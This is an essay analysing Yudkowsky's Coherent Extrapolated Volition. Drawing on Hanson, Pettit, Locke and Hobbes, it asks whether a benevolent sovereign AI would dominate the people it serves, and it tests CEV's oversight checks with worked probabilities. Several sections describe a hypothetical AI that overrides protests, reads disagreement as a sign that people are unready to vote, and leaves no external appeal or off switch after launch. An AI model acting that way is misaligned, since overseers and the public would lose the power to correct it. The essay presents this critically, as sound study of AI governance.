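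Yudkowsky's own argument implies that CEV can't define what is right. In 2004 he had justified it more modestly, as "just my attempt not to be a jerk". On that justification, CEV is a way to share a decision fairly among people who may never agree, so it resembles an election more than a divine revelation.

### "No moral authority"

When asked what happens if someone disagrees with CEV, Yudkowsky answered that it has "no moral authority", except for someone "foolish enough to regard it as a god". He said he wouldn't have to change his opinions to match it, since the extrapolation might be wrong, a different initial dynamic might have worked out differently, or his own extrapolated volition might disagree with humanity's. This is sensible if CEV is like an election, because people who vote for the losing side don't have to decide they were mistaken.

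But in the same answer he calls it silly and even dangerous to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". According to Arbital, if a trustworthy and intelligent enough AI reports that, after thinking about it for a while, you would not want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that you can't use his theory of morality to settle debates "unless you can build a Friendly AI".

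These passages give the machine the authority of an expert. A patient has no duty to obey a blood test, but may be making a bad mistake by ignoring it. Yudkowsky can consistently deny that CEV has any right to be obeyed, but it is harder for him to deny that its output would be strong evidence, at least about what people would think on reflection.

People might confuse the two kinds of authority. In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a 1966 study in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the Bible's story of Joshua's army killing everyone in Jericho. Two thirds approved of Joshua's actions, and 26 per cent totally disapproved. Tamarin gave 168 other children the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7 per cent approved. Yudkowsky concludes that the word "God" can switch off a person's morality, and warns readers that they may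 have a similar switch.

The study's two versions differed in more than the mention of God, since Joshua is also a national hero in Israel and General Lin is not. The subjects were also children aged 8 to 14, and adults might be harder to sway. Still, being told that "a superintelligence has worked out that you would agree" could easily have the same effect on people with no religious background.

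Yudkowsky advises such people to keep their own judgement. He would see no reason to follow a stone tablet found in the fabric of the universe that read "Pain Is Good". One commenter on the essay disagreed and would have given up the intuition that pain is bad, arguing that following the tablet is "what 'morality' means". Yudkowsky can call that reader foolish, but he can't design CEV to stop people from thinking that way.

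### "An external god"

Yudkowsky says that under CEV, humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god, because the content of CEV's decisions would come from human minds. He would still prefer such a god to extinction, and writes that "Applied Theology is still a definite option" if CEV doesn't work out.

Samantha Atkins, another of Yudkowsky's questioners, thought that whatever he called the machine, it would be an alien "gift" to fix what humanity could not. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and their donors were human and intended things to get fixed, so humanity was solving its own problems, if "on a highly abstract level". That level is very abstract, because a small group of people would have built the machine and most of humanity would have had no part in deciding to switch it on.

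Something can come from human minds and still be a god. In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued that people had created God by taking their own best qualities, imagining them without limits, and worshipping the result as a separate being. If he was right, believers experienced a product of their own minds as a power outside themselves. CEV's origin in human minds is therefore not enough to make its verdict ours.

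We can easily see Fred's wish for box B as his own, because he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. In a long extrapolation, each improved Fred might approve of the next, but that does not mean the original Fred would approve of the last. If each version kept, say, 95 per cent of what the one before it valued, only about 8 per cent of the original Fred's values would remain after fifty steps (0.95⁵⁰), although no single version would have noticed much of a change.

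However, shock alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. They would have been wrong, and arguments they already half accepted could perhaps have persuaded many of them of that. A reasonable test of whether a distant verdict is still ours is whether we could reason our way to it from our current views.

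A wish that Fred would find "blankly incomprehensible" fails this test. Yudkowsky seems to feel the difficulty, since he can imagine turning the world over to a volition he could not understand but "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". A commenter on his later account raises a grimmer possibility from the philosopher David Sobel's criticism of ideal adviser theories. A perfected version of you might find your present life so inferior that it recommended your death. The commenter suggested giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills you could acquire with enough time and resources. This would make the adviser easier to recognise, but the AI would lose any moral insight beyond that limit.

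So the reply works well over short distances of extrapolation, and fairly well over medium ones. Over long distances, it makes little difference to Fred whether the incomprehensible voice belongs to his remote descendant or to a god.

### A silent judge

Yudkowsky guesses that CEV would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by displaying its reasoning, and he thinks complete silence might be a suitable response to someone who disagreed. He wants people to invent their own philosophies. The extrapolation predicts how people would work out an answer, so if they only ever consulted their extrapolated volitions, it would eventually have nothing left to predict except that they would consult it.

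Silence does make the machine less like the God of Mount Sinai, who gives people laws and demands their allegiance, and more like providence, which sends good and bad harvests without explanation. If every slaughterhouse in the world stopped working overnight, people would guess that extrapolated humanity objected to killing animals, and many would defer to that guess. They could not tell whether the shutdown came from a moral discovery or a programming error.

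Keeping the background rules few and simple would help people live with them as they live with gravity, but unlike gravity, a ban on meat needs justification. Publishing the machine's reasons might make some people lazy about ethics, as Yudkowsky fears, but people have been able to read Aristotle's reasons for more than two thousand years and still do philosophy.

### A standard with an enforcer

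An ideal observer takes no action. If philosophers misjudge how he would react, they have made a mistake in moral theory that later philosophers can correct. A sovereign AI would estimate what humanity would want and then act on the estimate. Extrapolated humanity might want something wrong, the AI might misjudge what extrapolated humanity would want, or the AI might fail to carry out its own conclusions. The God of classical theism makes none of these mistakes. Neither does the ideal observer, because Firth rules out the first by definition and the observer neither estimates nor acts, so the other two can't arise.

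Even a very accurate machine could go wrong in this way. Suppose it chose thirty background rules, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being what extrapolated humanity wanted. The chance that all thirty were correct would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. Getting twenty-nine out of thirty right would be remarkably good for a moral philosopher, but a ruler with that record would be imposing a mistaken rule on everyone alive.

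Believers hold that God knows what is right and has the power to bring it about. A sovereign AI running CEV would combine a fallible version of each, and the likeness to God lies mainly in that combination. The standard alone is not enough, since philosophers have discussed Firth's observer for more than seventy years and he poses no danger to anyone. Power alone is not enough either, because the paperclip machine would have it too.

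Governments also make and enforce rules, but citizens can read a statute and check whether the police are following it. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the lawmaker would be extrapolated humanity, which would exist only in the machine's predictions. The machine would therefore be both the enforcer and the only source of information about what the lawmaker wanted. Prophets have often claimed to hold this position under a god, and the machine would hold it even if its designers sincerely denied that it had any moral authority.

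In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky writes that even if a great light in the sky told us to kill babies, "it would still be your own decision to follow it". The same would be true of an oracle that only reported humanity's extrapolated wishes, but a sovereign AI would not need anyone to follow it. A person who thought CEV had got something wrong could go on thinking so, as Yudkowsky says he might, while the AI changed the world anyway.

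## Whether a benevolent AI ruler would wrong the people it serves

Suppose that the AI correctly works out what humanity would want, that those wants are good, and that the AI fulfills them. Nobody starves or dies of cancer, and people have more freedom in their daily lives than they have now. A critic who thinks the AI would still wrong people can object only to its position as ruler.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

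The economist Robin Hanson came close to this objection in *Two Visions of Heritage* (December 2008), part of a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Hanson contrasted two ideas of what the present will pass on to the future. In his own vision, values come from a long history of competition and will keep changing. In the vision he attributed to Yudkowsky, a small team of geniuses designs an AI that suddenly takes over the world and can erase the rest of our inheritance more thoroughly than the biblical flood. From then on there is "a God to rule us all, that does and makes what it loves". Hanson expected the team to tell this God to love them, their descendants and their associates.

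Yudkowsky replied two days later in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that he had said over and over that the programmers do not install their own values, but use CEV to refer the question to humanity. He described himself as a strong individualist whose most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. When he tried to picture a good superintelligence, he imagined it setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishing when nobody needed it any more. He thought this could count as a god ruling over everyone only if ageing and death already count as a malevolent god.

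Yudkowsky also denied that he was "declaring total war on the rest of humanity". The version of Hanson's post in the published collection of the debate does not mention war, but Hanson made the charge in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply. He wrote that you can love Suzy, or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but "even very meta loves are loves". Wanting everyone to get what they would wish for on reflection may be superior to other wishes, Hanson argued, but it is still Yudkowsky's wish, and many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as "an act of war against them".

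Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie fairly among three people behaves better than someone who takes all of it, even if both are doing what they value. He added that by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy.

Yudkowsky was right about favouritism. CEV gives the programmers no larger share than anyone else, so Hanson was wrong about whom the machine would be told to love. They disagreed less about "meta loves" than either of them suggested. Yudkowsky had already written in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and the pie example shows only that this decision is fair. If three hikers find a pie and one of them grabs the knife, refuses to discuss it, and cuts three equal slices, the other two can't complain about the size of their slices, but they can complain that they had no say in how the pie was divided.

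Washington is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. We admire Washington's restraint because he gave power back to institutions that other people ran, whereas the programmers would give theirs to a machine. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed out that Washington also led a violent revolution and crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, so not everyone he governed saw him as declining to rule.

Yudkowsky also did not answer Hanson's prediction about war. He defended the plan as fair, but Hanson argued that many people would not see it as fair. Their reaction would be a good reason to expect a fight, though it would not prove them right, since slaveholders also regarded abolition as an attack on them.

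In *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power to avoid taking over the world. He argued that doing nothing is also a choice, and that it leaves sick people ill. A ruler with unlimited power also can't justify restraining people by saying they might rebel, and if he restrains them anyway, he is a tyrant.

Hanson answered by imagining a ring of power on a pedestal, with a dozen people standing around it. He said he would grab the ring himself if they could not make a deal, someone else was about to grab it, and he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. He then said he had not meant to express dissatisfaction with Yudkowsky's plans. He objected only that people who overestimated the chance of such a scenario would neglect other important ones.

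Hanson therefore did not think it was always wrong to take such power. But his excuse applies only when no deal is possible, and a team with no rival close behind it could not use it. The excuse also covers only taking the ring, not holding it over the other eleven people afterwards.

### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has spent decades on what is wrong with living under someone like that. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that a free person is one who has no master. Applied to AI, his argument runs:

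1. You are unfree in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it at will.
2. A kind master who never interferes still has that power.
3. So a kind master's slave is unfree.
4. A sovereign AI would have the power to interfere at will in anyone's choices.
5. So everyone under a sovereign AI would be unfree, however kind it was.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference as removing one of your options, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is subjection to someone who could do this at will. Suppose your employer could fire you for speaking about the government but lets you say what you like at election time. You speak freely only because your employer permits it. You can be dominated in this way for years without knowing it.

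Pettit counts such a power as a serious wrong only if it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing your own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He also distinguishes an agent that has power over you from one that might come to have it. The possibility that somebody will build a sovereign AI is worrying, but it makes nobody unfree today. People would lose their freedom when the machine gained its power, even if it then did nothing. On this account, the man to whom Yudkowsky gives unlimited power would dominate others however well he used it, until he gave it up or put it under their control.

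CEV's defenders could deny the fourth premise. The machine would act only where humanity's extrapolated wishes cohere, so it could not persecute you on a whim. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks that external checks on a powerful agent reduce domination and self-restraint does not. He makes an exception for something inside the agent that disables it, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A goal built into a machine might fall under this exception. It would be more reliable than a master's good nature, which can give way to anger.

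But the goal would stop the machine only from doing what extrapolated humanity does not want. Imagine that a hypnotist makes a slave's master able to do only what the whole village would want on reflection. The slave is much safer, but he still can't refuse an order. Neither can the villagers, because the master acts on what they would want without asking them. The power is no longer capricious, but the people under it still have no control over it, and I think that lack of control is enough to support Pettit's conclusion.

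A common objection is that Pettit's definition of domination covers too much, since a gentle giant could overpower his neighbours and any parent could hurt a small child. Pettit accepts that in a state of nature, with no law, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. Some feminist philosophers find this unfair to people who look after others, and say that unequal power is domination only when someone abuses it. By their definition, a benevolent AI would not dominate anyone, but nor would a violent-tempered husband dominate a wife who always managed to placate him.

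The usual defence of parents' power over their children is that the law punishes parents who abuse it. That defence isn't available to a sovereign AI, which would have no law above it, like a parent in the state of nature. Still, it would lack one of the nastier features of human masters, which is that people may have to flatter them, as a wife might her husband or a courtier his king. Nobody would gain anything by flattering a machine that acts on what humanity as a whole would want.

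Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, thinks being inferior to another person is a deeper evil than being vulnerable to their power. He calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body, and he would presumably say the same about ranking one below a machine. If he is right, a world where everyone lives under the same AI and nobody ranks above anyone else would lack much of what was wrong with slavery. Pettit replies that slaves complain first of being vulnerable to their masters' power, and only then of ranking below them. Slavery can't settle the dispute, because slaves suffer both evils. Under an AI ruler, people would be vulnerable without ranking below another person. I find Pettit more convincing here, because people whom a machine could move from their homes at any time would have a grievance even if it could move everyone else too.

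### Whether ageing can dominate

On the standard republican view, only agents can dominate, so weather and disease do so only metaphorically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A flooded river and a lord who raises the drawbridge may keep you at home on the same days, but only the lord could have decided to let you cross. An AI that keeps a rule in force is like the lord, while ageing is like the river, even though ageing also binds everyone without their consent and is much harsher than anything a benevolent machine would do.

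Yudkowsky's comparison therefore does not answer Pettit, though it shows that domination is not the worst thing that can happen to people. Many would rather live for centuries under a machine ruler than die at eighty without one, and they could reasonably make that choice and still resent having a master.

A sufficiently powerful AI would also become responsible for the natural harms it did not prevent. Death from old age is a misfortune as long as nobody can prevent it, but if an AI could prevent it and did not, the death would be the result of a policy. The same would be true of floods and earthquakes. Yudkowsky's own argument about doing nothing leads to this conclusion.

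Yudkowsky's account of the AI's retirement includes two different events, fading and vanishing. An AI that fell silent but could return would be like an employer who never comes to the office but can still fire you. An AI that changed how human cells age and then destroyed itself would leave nobody in charge. People would be subject to the new biology as they are to the old, and Pettit's objection would no longer apply. Some philosophers, such as Dorothea Gädeke, think that social structures, as well as agents, can dominate people, and they might still object to rules that someone had designed. But Yudkowsky presents the vanishing only as his own idea of what a good superintelligence would do. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he says he is barred from programming it in, because that would impose his values on everyone else.

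### Pettit's view applied to software

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies Pettit's view to the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. One example is a man who shops online for an engagement ring and has to use a private browser window, because targeted advertisements on other devices could spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do, even though none has stopped him from doing anything. The case is mild, since he can easily avoid the problem. A government could also regulate the company behind the algorithm, whereas the programmers of a sovereign AI would have given up control of it.

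Hamilton also discusses an opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram. They think government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials no discretion, and does not become hungry, proud or moody. Their argument is fairly persuasive for a program that scores loan applications. Even there, they want citizens to have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that the program doesn't just transmit its makers' will.

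A sovereign AI could be an agent in Pettit's sense, meaning something that can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of them. To dominate people, it would have to know that it had the power to interfere with them, but Pettit does not require it to be conscious. Yudkowsky suggests in *Not Taking Over the World* that programmers could build a machine without feelings, but that would make no difference here. Limiting the machine to fixed routines would not be enough either. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards who only follow plans drawn up in advance, but who would still dominate the people on the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

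Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with much less power than Yudkowsky's. It has a limited mandate, and human institutions can override it and must regularly renew its authority. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Legislators can change the mandate of a central bank that has too much independence, but there is no obvious institution to reform if the domination comes from the gap in ability between humans and the machine. The limits may also erode by consent, because legislatures that saw the machine do one job well could lawfully give it more, until they had little left to do themselves.

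Rost thinks this calls for new theory, because Pettit assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. I doubt that new theory is needed. Patients can't follow everything a surgeon knows, but they have some control because they can refuse the operation. If people had no comparable way to refuse the AI, Pettit's theory already clearly implies that it dominates them. The theory doesn't provide a remedy, and there may not be one.

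### "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots arrive to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over any work or hobby that might injure someone, and they treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. They have no malice and want nothing for themselves. In the CEV paper, Yudkowsky uses the story as an example of an AI that protects human life and prevents distress but cares nothing for liberty. He writes that in such a world "the future of humankind is lost".

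In his view, the robots' makers made the same mistake as programmers who give an AI ten commandments. If he is right, the way to prevent too much care is to give an AI a more complete set of values, one that includes people's wish for freedom.

Pettit would diagnose the problem differently. Suppose someone repairs the robots so that they value liberty and let people ski, drive and be miserable if they want to. Almost everyone would be far better off, and Yudkowsky would be right to count this as an enormous improvement. But people would be skiing because the robots let them. If the robots later concluded that skiing was a mistake, the skiers could do no more about it than Williamson's characters can.

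The importance of that remaining complaint depends partly on whether people could forget about it. You could ski for years without thinking of the robots, but if they had once stopped a sport you loved, you would probably think of them every time you took up another.

### Few rules, easily learned

The background rules that Yudkowsky imagines would keep life under CEV from resembling the story. They would be few and easy to learn, and would not govern the details of individual lives. People could understand how the rules worked, and so predict and manipulate the world around them. He thinks this would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system.

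A few short, published rules would give people real protection, because they could make plans without having to guess how the AI would respond. But the rules would limit only how the AI used its power. It would still have all of that power, including the power to change the rules.

Yudkowsky also deliberately leaves these protections out of the initial dynamic. He writes that they are guesses, that they add complexity, and that they might be hard to remove once built in. He expects humanity's extrapolated wishes to supply something like them, and guesses that the system that replaces the initial dynamic will have a bill of rights. Someone deciding whether to let the programmers start the machine would therefore have only his prediction that such protections would follow.

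In the questions printed with the CEV paper, Christian Rovner, who came to see himself as a pure libertarian, worried that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that building libertarianism into the AI would mean making that choice for all of humanity. He had once ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but had come to think that such a rule would remove much of what makes up human life. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is "in fact wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows for coercion".

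This is an honest answer, but a procedure that may or may not forbid others to touch you without your consent is more intrusive than a rule that does, because you have to wait to find out whether you are protected.

### Atkins and growing up

Samantha Atkins, who called the machine an alien "gift", also objected that it would solve humanity's problems from outside, when humanity ought to grow until it could deal with them itself. She asked why human beings should not be the ones to improve themselves recursively.

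Atkins's alternative, in which people become superintelligent themselves, avoids creating a master only if nearly everyone advances together, and people might not improve at the same speed. The first to become superintelligent would have the same power over everyone else that the AI would have had, and nothing would oblige them to consult anyone's extrapolated wishes. The alternative also takes time, which humanity may not have if someone is about to build a paperclip-making AI that would cause human extinction, a mistake humanity could not learn from.

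Yudkowsky replied that he meant CEV to be temporary, giving humanity "a breathing space to grow up". If the AI prevented only catastrophes, people could still learn from their mistakes in love, work and politics. But they would get no practice at keeping their own species alive, the skill they would need most once the AI stopped protecting them.

Emergencies can excuse acts that would otherwise be wrong. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger without consent because the stranger would otherwise die and can't be asked, but once the patient wakes up, the doctor needs consent to continue. Humanity can already be asked, so starting a sovereign AI without asking would be excusable only if the danger were too urgent for discussion. Even then, whoever started it would owe people a say as soon as the danger had passed.

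Yudkowsky describes how people's direct votes could eventually take over from the AI's predictions. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would come closer to what the AI predicted they would want on reflection. He thinks the change would need no special rule, because direct voting is a bad idea only while people's decisions are far from their volitions. But the AI would judge how large that gap was, whereas an ordinary guardian must give up control when the child reaches an age set by law. Under CEV, people's disagreement with the AI's estimate of their wishes would give it evidence that they were not yet ready to vote.

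## What appeal remains once the system is running

The AI might not work as intended. For example, the programmers might have defined "knew more" poorly, or the AI might misjudge what people would want. The people living under it would then need some way to get the mistake corrected.

### Appeal and self-correction

An external appeal, unlike self-correction, goes to someone outside the system who can overturn its decision. A bank that notices it has charged you twice and refunds the money has corrected itself. If the bank insists the charge was right and you take it to court, that is an external appeal. The court needs its own access to the evidence, because a judge who saw only the bank's summary of your account would usually side with the bank. The court also has to act before the loss becomes permanent.

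Self-correction is quicker and cheaper than outside correction, and it fixes most of the mistakes in any well-run organisation. CEV would have plenty of it. Yudkowsky expects the AI to use its greater intelligence to search for errors and for anything people would later regret. But self-correction fails when the fault lies in whatever does the checking. A metre tape that has stretched by 2 per cent still gives its own length as one metre, so you need another tape to find the fault.

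John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), made this kind of appeal the test of political society. People who can take their disputes to a common judge live in a civil society, and people who can't are still in a state of nature, where everyone judges his own case. An absolute monarch is therefore in a state of nature with his subjects, since nobody can decide between him and them "fairly, and indifferently, and with Authority". His subjects may have excellent courts for their quarrels with one another, but Locke compared anyone satisfied with those courts to someone who guards against polecats and foxes but thinks it safe to be eaten by lions.

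Locke thought that early peoples often trusted one excellent man to rule without safeguards because they were sure of his goodness and wisdom. Then he died, and his successors were different. This argument applies to CEV much better than Locke's best-known complaint about absolute rulers, that power makes bad men worse, which may not be true of a machine. CEV's initial dynamic may write its own successor, so even people who were rightly sure of the first system would need a way to deal with the second.

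### The mortal god and the appeal to heaven

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), denied that anyone could judge a sovereign. He argued that people escape a war of all against all by giving their combined strength to one man or assembly, which he called a "mortal god". Because each subject has authorised everything the sovereign does, anyone who accuses the sovereign of injustice accuses himself. The sovereign can still act wickedly, but he answers for it only to God.

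CEV contains a similar idea, since the AI is supposed to act on your own wishes, and if you objected, you would be quarrelling with yourself. But Hobbes's subjects make an agreement, while CEV relies only on a prediction that people would agree. A bank can't take out a loan in your name just because it correctly predicted that you would apply for one.

Hobbes also argued, without relying on any agreement, that if a judge could punish the sovereign, that judge would be the real sovereign, and someone else would have to judge him, "and so continually without end". Modern constitutions avoid this regress by dividing power among groups that can check one another. Courts can strike down laws, legislators can remove judges, and voters can remove legislators. Hobbes expected divided powers to destroy each other, but several such governments have lasted for more than a century. This arrangement requires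 that no group be able to overpower all the others, and a sovereign AI could.

Even Hobbes allowed subjects to defend their own lives against the sovereign, and he held that they owe him obedience only while he can protect them. Locke went further in the *Second Treatise*, writing that people with no judge on earth may "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant that they may resist by force and leave God to judge whether they were right. He didn't expect constant rebellion, because he thought people put up with a great deal before they rebel.

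Neither remedy would work against a superintelligence. A king's power depends on other people. Locke warned that a man who commands 100,000 others is more dangerous than 100,000 separate men, but those soldiers can desert, and kings have fallen when their troops refused to fire. An AI with its own factories and robots would not need troops, and it would probably see a revolt coming. Under Hobbes's condition, people owe obedience for as long as they are protected, so an AI that protected them perfectly from one another would keep its claim to their obedience for ever, even if it was wrong about everything else.

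Locke also thought you may kill a highwayman who threatens your life for a few pence, but may not hurt a man who cheats you of £100, because a court can restore your money but not your life. He thought that telling people they may change their government once they are in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief", so they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape from it. Against a sovereign AI, that right would be useful only before the programmers irrevocably start the machine. This partly supports Hanson's prediction that many people would treat the attempt as an act of war. But Locke allowed force only where someone has blocked the way to the law. While courts and governments can still stop the programmers, his argument is a reason to go to them and does not justify violence.

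### Five checks

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains five checks on CEV, listed here roughly in the order in which they would operate.

| Check | Who decides | On what evidence | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown for chaos | The AI | How unpredictable and contradictory it finds people's wishes | It can call a programmer only before launch, but might still stop itself afterwards |
| Last Judge | One person | A forecast of the outcome | A single decision before launch |
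| Off switch | The programmers | Whatever they know by then | Launch |
| Escape hatch | Extrapolated humanity, as the AI predicts it | The AI's own extrapolation | As long as the AI, or its successor, keeps the procedure |
| Direct voting | Living people | Their own judgement | No end date; it starts when their decisions are close enough to their extrapolated wishes |

The shutdown is supposed to make a hopeless attempt "fail visibly and safely". It applies if people's wishes do not cohere, if the AI can't predict human moral judgements at all, or if it predicts them well and discovers that people don't want a machine without a soul to predict them. Yudkowsky would let the AI try two orders of calculation and extrapolate to different distances before it gave up, but he forbids it to force an answer. This is a good safeguard against confusion but not against confident error, because an AI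 that wrongly finds 95 per cent agreement would detect no chaos and so would not shut down.

The programmers would choose the Last Judge for tolerance and broad-mindedness. He can answer only yes or no, because a judge who could send back comments would be designing the future. The arrangement reverses the Christian last judgment, in which God judges human beings, by having a human being judge the machine. Of the five checks, this is the closest to an external appeal, since the judge is separate from the system and can stop it. But he hears no complaints from the people affected, because nothing has happened to them yet, and he depends on the system for his evidence.

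The judge's task is also very hard, because even a good future would shock him. Yudkowsky considers the shock guaranteed, and imagines a humanity that has abolished private property, or has uploaded everyone whether they like it or not. In another of his examples, extrapolated humanity decides that nobody should push babies into becoming ordinary human beings, and lets them grow into something else. The judge would see the "weeping and bereft parents" and read wise philosophical justifications. If he blocks whatever horrifies him, people today would have a veto over the future. If he discounts his horror, he may be argued into approving a disaster, since a superintelligence could make a very good case for almost anything.

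Yudkowsky also never commits to having a judge. He leaves that decision to a future theory of Friendly AI and to a general rule that you should trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Under that rule, the programmers would not launch the AI until it was much better than they were at checking an AI. That is sensible, but if they then left the checking to the AI, it would again be correcting itself. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that a judge would not make it less urgent to work out what goal an AI should have, since nobody can reliably tell a good goal from one that would turn out far worse than extinction. A judge with an accurate forecast would have an easier task than someone choosing a goal in the abstract, but he would still need to know what to look for.

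The programmers have their own off switch. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Adjusting a running CEV until it gave the answers they liked would be taking over the world, but they may always refuse to continue.

The distinction no longer holds if the programmers can stop one design and start another, because someone who rejects futures until he sees one he likes is steering. Yudkowsky notices this and allows about three tries. Choosing one of three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and sixteen tries would give them four bits. Limiting the number of tries also reduces the risk of approving a faulty design. If a bad team submitted only faulty designs to a judge who missed one faulty design in five, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, after three tries and 97 per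 cent after sixteen.

### After the launch

After launch, the remaining means of appeal are the AI's ability to stop itself, the escape hatch and the prospect of a vote. The escape hatch lets extrapolated humanity end or replace the system. Yudkowsky says he didn't have to add it separately, because it follows from doing what people would want. "If we scream, the rules change", he writes, and if people would predictably scream later, the rules change now.

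A protest counts only as evidence about what people would want on reflection. Suppose a programming error makes the AI exaggerate how much people value safety, and it bans mountaineering. Climbers protest, but the AI keeps the ban because it predicts that wiser climbers would be glad of it. When the AI considers whether extrapolated humanity wants the system to end, the same error makes it predict that people would be terrified to lose their protector. It also takes the climbers' disagreement as a sign that people are not ready to vote. The error that caused the ban has also disabled each of these ways of removing it. The shutdown for chaotic wishes would not help either, because the AI finds people's wishes clear.

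Many faults would be easier to find. If the AI predicted a good harvest and the crop failed, it would learn that something was wrong. It could also test short extrapolations, for example by predicting what medical students would think about organ transplants after five years of training and then waiting to see. It could not test long extrapolations this way. If it predicted what someone would want after learning everything the AI knows and thinking for fifty years, that version of the person would never exist to correct it. Long extrapolations are also the ones that would most often lead the AI to overrule what people say they want.

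A defender of CEV could compare the AI to a supreme court, since nobody above the court can correct its mistakes either. But later judges can overturn the court's decisions, and they will have grown up in different times and read different books. The AI's successor would be whatever the AI predicted that people would want, so it could have the same fault.

### What a judge is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection a review before launch would give. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the design has a serious fault, and that the Last Judge catches 80 per cent of serious faults. The chance of launching a fault for good is

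0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. Now suppose that five people review the design independently and any of them can stop it. The chance falls to

0.10 × 0.20⁵ = 0.000032

which is about 0.003 per cent, or one in 31,000. On these figures, the obvious solution is to appoint more judges.

But real reviews are not independent. The reviewers would all read a forecast from the same AI. They would share the blind spots of their time, just as five broad-minded Americans in 1800 might all have approved a future with slavery. A reviewer who knows that four respected colleagues have approved will probably look less hard for a reason to say no.

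Suppose, then, that half of the faults a single judge misses are ones that nobody could see from the AI's forecast. That is 10 per cent of all faults. Each reviewer catches eight out of nine of the rest, independently of the others. One reviewer still leaves a 2 per cent chance of launching a fault, but five now leave

0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵) ≈ 0.010

or 1 per cent, which is about three hundred times the earlier figure. Two reviewers would already have brought it down to 1.1 per cent, so the other three are nearly useless. It would be much better to give reviewers different evidence. One team could build its own model of what humanity wants, for instance, while another inspected the code without seeing the forecast.

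Extra reviewers also make it more likely that one will stop a good design. If each of five reviewers independently rejects a good design one time in five, which is plausible when even a good future is shocking, all five will approve it only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

A 2 per cent chance of a permanent fault would be well worth taking if somebody else were about to start a machine with an even chance of killing everyone, but reckless if humanity could safely spend another thirty years checking. In his later account, Yudkowsky proposes CEV only for builders who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. A team that saw a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault would not qualify. A team's confidence would not count as another review anyway, because the team would be judging its own work.

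### The 5 per cent and the 80 per cent

Two of the hardest cases for these checks come from the 2004 paper itself, and in neither of them does the machine malfunction.

In the first case, 5 per cent of humanity turn out on reflection to be pure libertarians, who reject any effect on people without their consent. The other 95 per cent would allow some such effects. Yudkowsky accepts that he might later find himself among the 5 per cent, having thrown away his one chance to free humanity, and writes "the hell with it". He thinks this would still be better than being dead.

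None of the checks would help the libertarians. Agreement among 95 per cent would not count as chaos. A Last Judge who refused every outcome that 5 per cent of people rejected would never approve anything. The escape hatch would open only if extrapolated humanity as a whole wanted it to, and the libertarians would lose a direct vote by nineteen to one. Yudkowsky's original coherence rules might have given more weight to strong opposition from a small group, but he later moved those rules out of the initial dynamic.

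A small minority that loses a vote in a democracy can still try to persuade the rest, though even Locke conceded that a few oppressed people can't overturn a settled state. Under CEV, the AI would already have predicted how everyone would respond to the libertarians' best arguments and concluded that the arguments fail. The libertarians would be like a litigant whose judge refuses to hear him because she has already imagined his speech. The AI's prediction may be accurate, but the libertarians would have no way to check it.

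In the other, nastier case, only 20 per cent of extrapolated humanity cares about kindness. Yudkowsky says the other 80 per cent might vote to disenfranchise that minority, or to make sure that they too grew up selfish. He refuses to rule this out in the code, because a programmer who tampers with CEV to get the right result might as well abandon it.

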